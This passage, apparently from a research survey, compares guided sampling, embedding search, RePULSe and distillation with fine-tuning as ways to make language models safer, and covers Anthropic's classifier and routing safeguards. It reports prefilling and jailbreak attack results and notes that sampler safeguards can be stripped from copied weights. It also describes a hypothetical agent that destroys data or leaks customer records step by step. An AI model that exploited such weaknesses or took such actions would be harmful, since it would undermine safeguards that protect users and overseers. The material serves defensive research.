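3. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment.

GGRO searches for good answers, like ordinary best-of-N. It doesn't sample from the tilted target distribution, because it inserts tokens and keeps the top-scoring segments.

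Lin and Zhang tested guided sampling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that didn't guide the sampling, to classify each attack as successful or not. They also counted refusals of harmless requests and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate answers to ordinary requests.

| Method | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Harmless requests refused, 8B | Helpfulness score, 8B |
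|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 67.8% | 6.0% | 8.03 |
| Rejection with a reward threshold | 47.1% | 68.6% | 1.6% | 8.57 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 0.4% | 8.67 |
| SEA | 42.2% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 7.34 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 59.4% | 3.6% | 8.75 |

On the 8B model, GGRO halved the success rate of attacks and raised the helpfulness score. It refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 but fewer than the unguided model. In a separate test, removing the gradient raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 38.0%, so choosing tokens by gradient reduced successful attacks more than rewriting segments alone. The gains were much smaller on the 3B model, but that test also used a weaker reward model, so the results don't show whether the language model or the reward model caused the difference.

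The independent judges and the test for excessive refusal make this a good comparison between samplers, but it doesn't show how they compare with fine-tuning, because no competing method received extra training and both frozen models had already been fine-tuned. About one attack in four still succeeded against the best method. A service can also block this attack by not letting users write the start of the model's answer.

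The evidence on SEA under prefilling is inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues reported no successful attacks on the 1B Instruct model in 50 requests, while Lin and Zhang found attack success rates of 42% and 64% on larger models. The two tests used different models, prompts and judges, any of which could explain the difference.

### Jailbreak prompts on larger models

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested five fine-tuned models with up to 20 billion parameters. The attacks came from WildJailbreak, a benchmark with harmful requests hidden in role-play, fiction and other misleading contexts.

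The method changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, without changing its words. It makes small random changes to the embeddings, scores the resulting answers with OpenAI's moderation service, and uses the differences in score to estimate which direction reduces harm. It then moves the embeddings in that direction and generates a new answer. Like guided sampling, this leaves the weights frozen, but it changes the model's input instead of tilting its output distribution.

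| Model | Flagged prompts out of 2,000, unguided | Flagged prompts, guided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because the same moderation service guided the method and judged the results. The search stopped as soon as the harm score fell below 0.1, so a zero mainly means that the search reached this threshold on every prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias compared the method with three other defences, but not with drawing new answers until the moderation service approved one, so it is unclear how much changing the embeddings helps.

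The unguided models were also fairly safe already, as only 0.9% to 13.9% of the attacks produced flagged answers. Gemma 3-1B had the highest rate before guidance and was the only model that still had failures afterwards. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest its small size or weaker safety training may be responsible. They conclude that their method amplifies a model's existing safety training but doesn't fully replace it.

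On 210 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, average harm scores didn't rise for any model. Saglam and Kalogerias take this as evidence that the method leaves ordinary answers intact. But harm scores don't measure needless refusals or less useful answers, so they aren't enough to support that conclusion.

### Long answers, agents and the largest models

These experiments leave out many of the conditions in which people now use language models. Saglam and Kalogerias limited answers to 128 tokens in their safety tests, and Lin and Zhang limited them to 256. A sampler that works on a short refusal may do much worse on a long technical report, because estimation errors can build up over longer text and a harmful detail may appear late in an answer that began well.

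None of the experiments tested agents, which use a language model to take actions such as running code or sending email. A sampler can discard a bad answer before anyone sees it, but it can't undo an action like sending an email. Best-of-N over complete tasks would therefore need a simulation in which every attempt could run without real effects. Without one, the sampler has to judge each action in advance by estimating its consequences.

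The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters, and the direct comparison with Safe RLHF used 3-billion-parameter models. A larger model may produce safe and useful answers more often, which would help a sampler, but it may also write harmful answers that a small scorer fails to detect. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

Both studies also used attacks fixed in advance. Lin and Zhang used one misleading opening, and Saglam and Kalogerias used prompts from existing benchmarks. An attacker who knows about the sampler could instead search for prompts on which its scorer fails. A fair comparison would give attackers the same number of attempts against the guided sampler and the fine-tuned model.

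## Costs, access and moving the sampler into the weights

The guided methods in those experiments often generated dozens of answers per request. With fine-tuning, the developer pays most of the cost before serving any requests, so which method is cheaper depends mainly on how many requests the developer expects to serve.

### When training pays for itself

Let T be the one-time cost of fine-tuning, minus any one-time cost of preparing the sampler, such as training a look-ahead network. Let g be the cost of generating an answer and s the cost of scoring it. If the developer also scores each of the fine-tuned model's answers once, a request costs g + s with fine-tuning and N × (g + s) with best-of-N. The total costs are equal after

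R = T / ((N − 1) × (g + s))

requests. The cost of building the scorer cancels out because both methods use one.

If fine-tuning costs $50,000 and each answer costs 0.1 cents to generate and 0.02 cents to score, a request costs 0.12 cents with the fine-tuned model, which generates and scores one answer, and 1.92 cents with best-of-16, which generates and scores 16. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall after about 2.8 million requests. A service with a million requests a day reaches that total in about three days, while an internal tool with a thousand a day takes more than seven years.

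Rejection sampling stops at the first answer that passes, so it averages 1/Z draws instead of N. The break-even point rises to about 790 million requests if the frozen model passes 95% of the time, and falls to about 420,000 if it passes 1% of the time. Sampling therefore costs least when the frozen model is already nearly safe, which usually means someone has already paid to fine-tune it.

A customer who buys access to a model pays for every draw, including the discarded ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, one 500-token answer costs 2 cents and sixteen cost 32 cents, excluding any charge for the prompt or the scorer. Madhow and colleagues write that best-of-N and particle methods cost at least twice as much as ordinary generation, because each needs at least two draws.

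Anthropic researchers put the compute for one scorer, a standalone safety classifier, at about 25% of the model's own. With that classifier, best-of-16 takes 20 times as much compute as one unchecked answer, while a fine-tuned model with a single check takes 1.25 times as much.

### Delay and streaming

Guided sampling can add delay as well as expense. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Most chat services display each word as the model writes it, so the user starts reading almost at once. A program that checks complete answers can't show anything until the ten seconds have passed and the scorer has finished. Drawing sixteen answers in parallel takes a little longer, because the program waits for the longest one. Drawing them in sequence takes 160 seconds.

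A fine-tuned model can't stream its answers either if the developer checks each one in full before releasing it. As a compromise, the developer can check and release 32 tokens at a time, which delays the text by about 0.6 seconds. The program can then stop an answer that turns harmful, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

Hidden reasoning adds tokens to each draw. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, sixteen complete draws take 88,000 tokens. Writing the reasoning once and drawing only the answer sixteen times takes 13,000. But all sixteen answers then follow from the same reasoning, and if that reasoning ends in a harmful plan, there may be no safe answer among them.

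### Who can use which method

Many developers can't choose freely because they don't have the model's weights. Each row of the table adds to the methods in the rows above it.

| Access to the frozen model | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Complete answers only | Rejection, best-of-N, prompt filters |
| Continuations of a partial answer | Blockwise search, learned baselines, sequential Monte Carlo with the frozen model as the proposal |
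| Next-token probabilities | Token reweighting, guided proposals, sampling with deletions |
| Weights and internal activations | Fine-tuning, gradient-based search, classifiers that read activations |

A service that lets customers supply a partial answer makes steering possible, but it also allows the prefilling attacks described earlier. If a service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, it can exclude every refusal, as truncation can.

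Developers who can reach a model only through its public interface can still change its prompt. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put a separate guard in front of such a model. The guard either blocks a request or adds a short risk report to the start of it before the model answers. A quick version of the guard reads the request once. A slower version uses an agent to gather evidence, which helps when an attacker spreads harmful intent across a long text. Xu and colleagues note that running the slower version on every request is impractical. The method changes the model's input and has no target distribution, so it isn't guided sampling in the sense used here.

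### Changing the rules and removing them

A developer can apply a policy change to a sampler the same day if it only involves a threshold, a list of banned terms or a written instruction to the scorer. The look-ahead network may still reflect the old policy, but the final check can enforce the new one immediately, though it will reject more draws. With fine-tuning, the developer has to pay for training again. In the example above, each version of the policy would have to last for 2.8 million requests before training became cheaper.

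Teaching a learned scorer a new distinction can take several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an update to a classifier that screens biology requests to Claude Fable 5. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, then retrained and tested the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version interrupted about 85% fewer biology conversations. The update didn't change Fable 5's own weights, so Anthropic didn't have to recheck the model's other abilities for harm from retraining.

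The same separation makes a sampler easy to remove. It is a separate program, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it, including a thief, a careless employee and every user of a model whose weights are public. Trained behaviour is stored in the weights, so a copied model that refuses dangerous requests will still refuse them. Fine-tuning therefore makes misuse of the weights harder, but it doesn't prevent it, because whoever has the weights can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training on harmful examples can undo much of its safety training. Since a sampler gives no protection against misuse of the weights, it can't replace safety training for a developer who publishes them.

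### Why agents are harder

A sampler can't undo a sent message or an executed command, so it has to check each of an agent's actions beforehand. It can draw several possible next actions, score them and carry out only one.

A deeper difficulty is that the agent's environment produces some of what follows. Suppose an agent moving a database picks a quick script 90% of the time and a slow script with a backup 10% of the time. The quick script destroys data half the time, depending on the state of a server that the agent can't inspect, and the slow script never does. The look-ahead values are 0.5 and 1, and the Doob formula lowers the share of the quick script from 90% to 82%. Even with these exact values, 41% of tasks still destroy data, because the server's state determines whether the quick script is safe. In ordinary text, the sampler would also steer the ending, so every answer would end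 safely.

The formula fails because the target distribution conditions on good luck as well as good choices. Limiting the risk of each action avoids this. For example, a rule that forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of irreversible damage excludes the quick script. The rule needs a good estimate of that chance, and a simulation can provide one only if it resembles the real server.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. A check that wrongly stops one in a thousand harmless actions interrupts 18% of tasks with 200 actions. Harm may also come from a sequence of actions that each look safe on their own. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a folder, then make the folder public fifty steps later. To catch this, the scorer needs either the earlier actions as input or a record of what the agent has moved and who can see it.

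Developers can reduce the problem by making more actions reversible. If the agent works on a copy of the database and its emails go out after a ten-minute delay, the program can again discard some bad attempts.

### Training a model to imitate the sampler

A compromise is to run the sampler during training and teach a model to reproduce its output. This form of distillation replaces the computation of many draws per request with a one-time computation during training.

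Distributional policy gradients, which did well in one of the comparisons above, work this way. The method minimises KL(t ‖ q), where t is the target and q is the model in training. Only one part of that divergence depends on the weights, and each training step moves them in the direction

average under t of the gradient of log q(y)

If the sampler can draw exactly from t, this is ordinary supervised training on the sampler's answers. Otherwise, the program draws from another distribution a and weights each answer by p(y) × tilt(y) / (Z × a(y)). When a is the frozen model and the tilt is 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, safe answers get a weight of 1/Z and unsafe ones get 0.

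In the simplest version of best-of-N distillation, the developer draws 16 answers to each training prompt and trains the model on the one the scorer rates highest. For 20,000 prompts, that takes 320,000 draws and as many scorer calls. At the prices in the worked example, these cost $384, not including the training itself. That is about what best-of-16 adds to the cost of 21,000 live requests.

The developer can also turn the effect of best-of-N into a reward. When no single answer is likely, best-of-N multiplies the probability of answer y by about

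N × F(y)^(N − 1)

where F(y) is the share of the frozen model's answers that score no higher than y. With N at 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. This is an exponential tilt after all, though of the answer's rank and not of its score. Ordinary RLHF with a reward of (N − 1) × log F(y) and a beta of 1 has best-of-N as its optimum.

With these methods, removing the last few unsafe answers barely lowers the training loss, though those answers may be what the developer cares about most. Suppose q matches a fully safe target t except that a share u of its answers is unsafe. Then KL(t ‖ q) is −log(1 − u), and cutting u from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats.

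### Searching for the worst answers

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address that weakness in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. If the model produces it once in a million draws, a training run with 100,000 draws has about a 10% chance of including it, but a popular service would still produce it many times a day.

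Their method, RePULSe, turns guided sampling around and uses it to find bad answers. It defines a target that favours low rewards:

b(y) = q(y) × exp(−k × r(y)) / (normalising constant)

Here q is the model in training and k sets how strongly the target favours bad answers. The target changes as q does, so it keeps pointing at the bad answers that the current model is most likely to give. A second language model, the proposal, learns to write them. Each training step then goes as follows:

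1. Draw answers from the proposal, and weight each by its probability under b divided by its probability under the proposal.
2. Use the weighted answers to bring the proposal closer to b.
3. Draw a separate set of answers from q and compute an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
4. Change the weights of q with that update, plus a term that lowers the log-probability of the weighted bad answers.

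The parameter alpha sets the strength of the added term, and when it is zero the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. For step 2, Zhao and colleagues adapted the contrastive method from their 2024 work because it is designed to cover the whole target. A proposal that produced only one kind of bad answer would leave the others unaffected.

The first experiment with RePULSe was small enough for the researchers to calculate probabilities exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and they added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly and then almost stopped reducing it. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a far lower probability, with nearly the same average reward.

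The larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writing up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model (on a range of about −7 to 7) or below −7 for the larger one (about −10 to 10). RePULSe draws two sets of answers per step, so each step takes roughly twice the computing time. For fairness, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of draws, which left RePULSe with half as many updates. It still offered a better trade-off between average reward (after the KL penalty) and the rate of bad answers than PPO or simpler reinforcement learning, with or without extra penalties for low rewards in the simpler method. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where bad answers were already rare. A version that searched for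 bad answers with q itself did worse than the one with a learned proposal.

RePULSe also seemed to resist attacks better. For each of ten new prompts, Zhao and colleagues searched for a ten-token ending that would provoke a bad answer. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers scored below the threshold. Ten prompts are too few to measure the size of the benefit.

The evidence also doesn't cover the rare failures that motivate the method. Each trained 135-million-parameter model wrote 50,000 test answers. Even if none of 50,000 independent answers were bad, that would only show a failure rate below 0.006%, or 60 in a million. The reward model that guided the training also decided which answers were bad. With a lower KL penalty, which made models take longer to finish learning, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues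 expect that more training would reverse this. They also warn that a model that starts out fairly safe may give the proposal too few bad answers to learn from, which is a concern for the models companies deploy today.

The proposal is a hazard because it is meant to produce harmful text. The danger is small with a 1-billion-parameter model, but a developer who used RePULSe on a leading model would have to guard the proposal as closely as the model itself.

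### What the weights don't keep

Distillation loses the sampler's strongest guarantees. The trained model can again produce answers that would fail the scorer. On a difficult prompt, a sampler can draw more answers or give up and refuse, but the trained model draws only once. Bounds on the sampler's distance from the target don't apply to the trained model, because training adds its own error. The developer also has to recalibrate any threshold using the trained model's answers.

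Keeping the final check, as GUARD does, restores the guarantee that every released answer has passed the scorer. Distillation then helps by reducing the number of answers the scorer rejects.

### What Anthropic deploys

Anthropic's current products also combine training with checks, but differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its safeguards are more permissive mainly in those two fields. Anthropic deliberately uses the fact that outside safeguards can be removed, so it can relax them for a customer it trusts without training a second model.

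When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that separate classifiers check for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute for biology requests.

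This is routing, not tilted sampling. Conditioning would redraw from Fable until an answer passed. Routing leaves Fable's distribution unchanged on the requests Fable answers and replaces it completely on the others. It resembles rejection with a limit of one draw, except that the fallback is a weaker model's answer instead of a fixed refusal. That answer is useful to ordinary users, but its safety depends on the weaker model's training and limited abilities.

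Routing also takes far less compute than drawing sixteen answers. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%. Anthropic put the next generation's extra compute at about 1%. In that version, a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. If a classifier that uses 25% as much compute as generation runs on that share, it adds about 1.4%, which is roughly in line with Anthropic's figure.

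*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that, in tests on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe combined with a small classifier could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone, at a hundredth of the compute. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

These safeguards have a good but imperfect record. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic later suspended the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it returned by July with a classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the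 jailbreak that led to new US export controls, though that figure covers only this one known technique.

Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It therefore keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.
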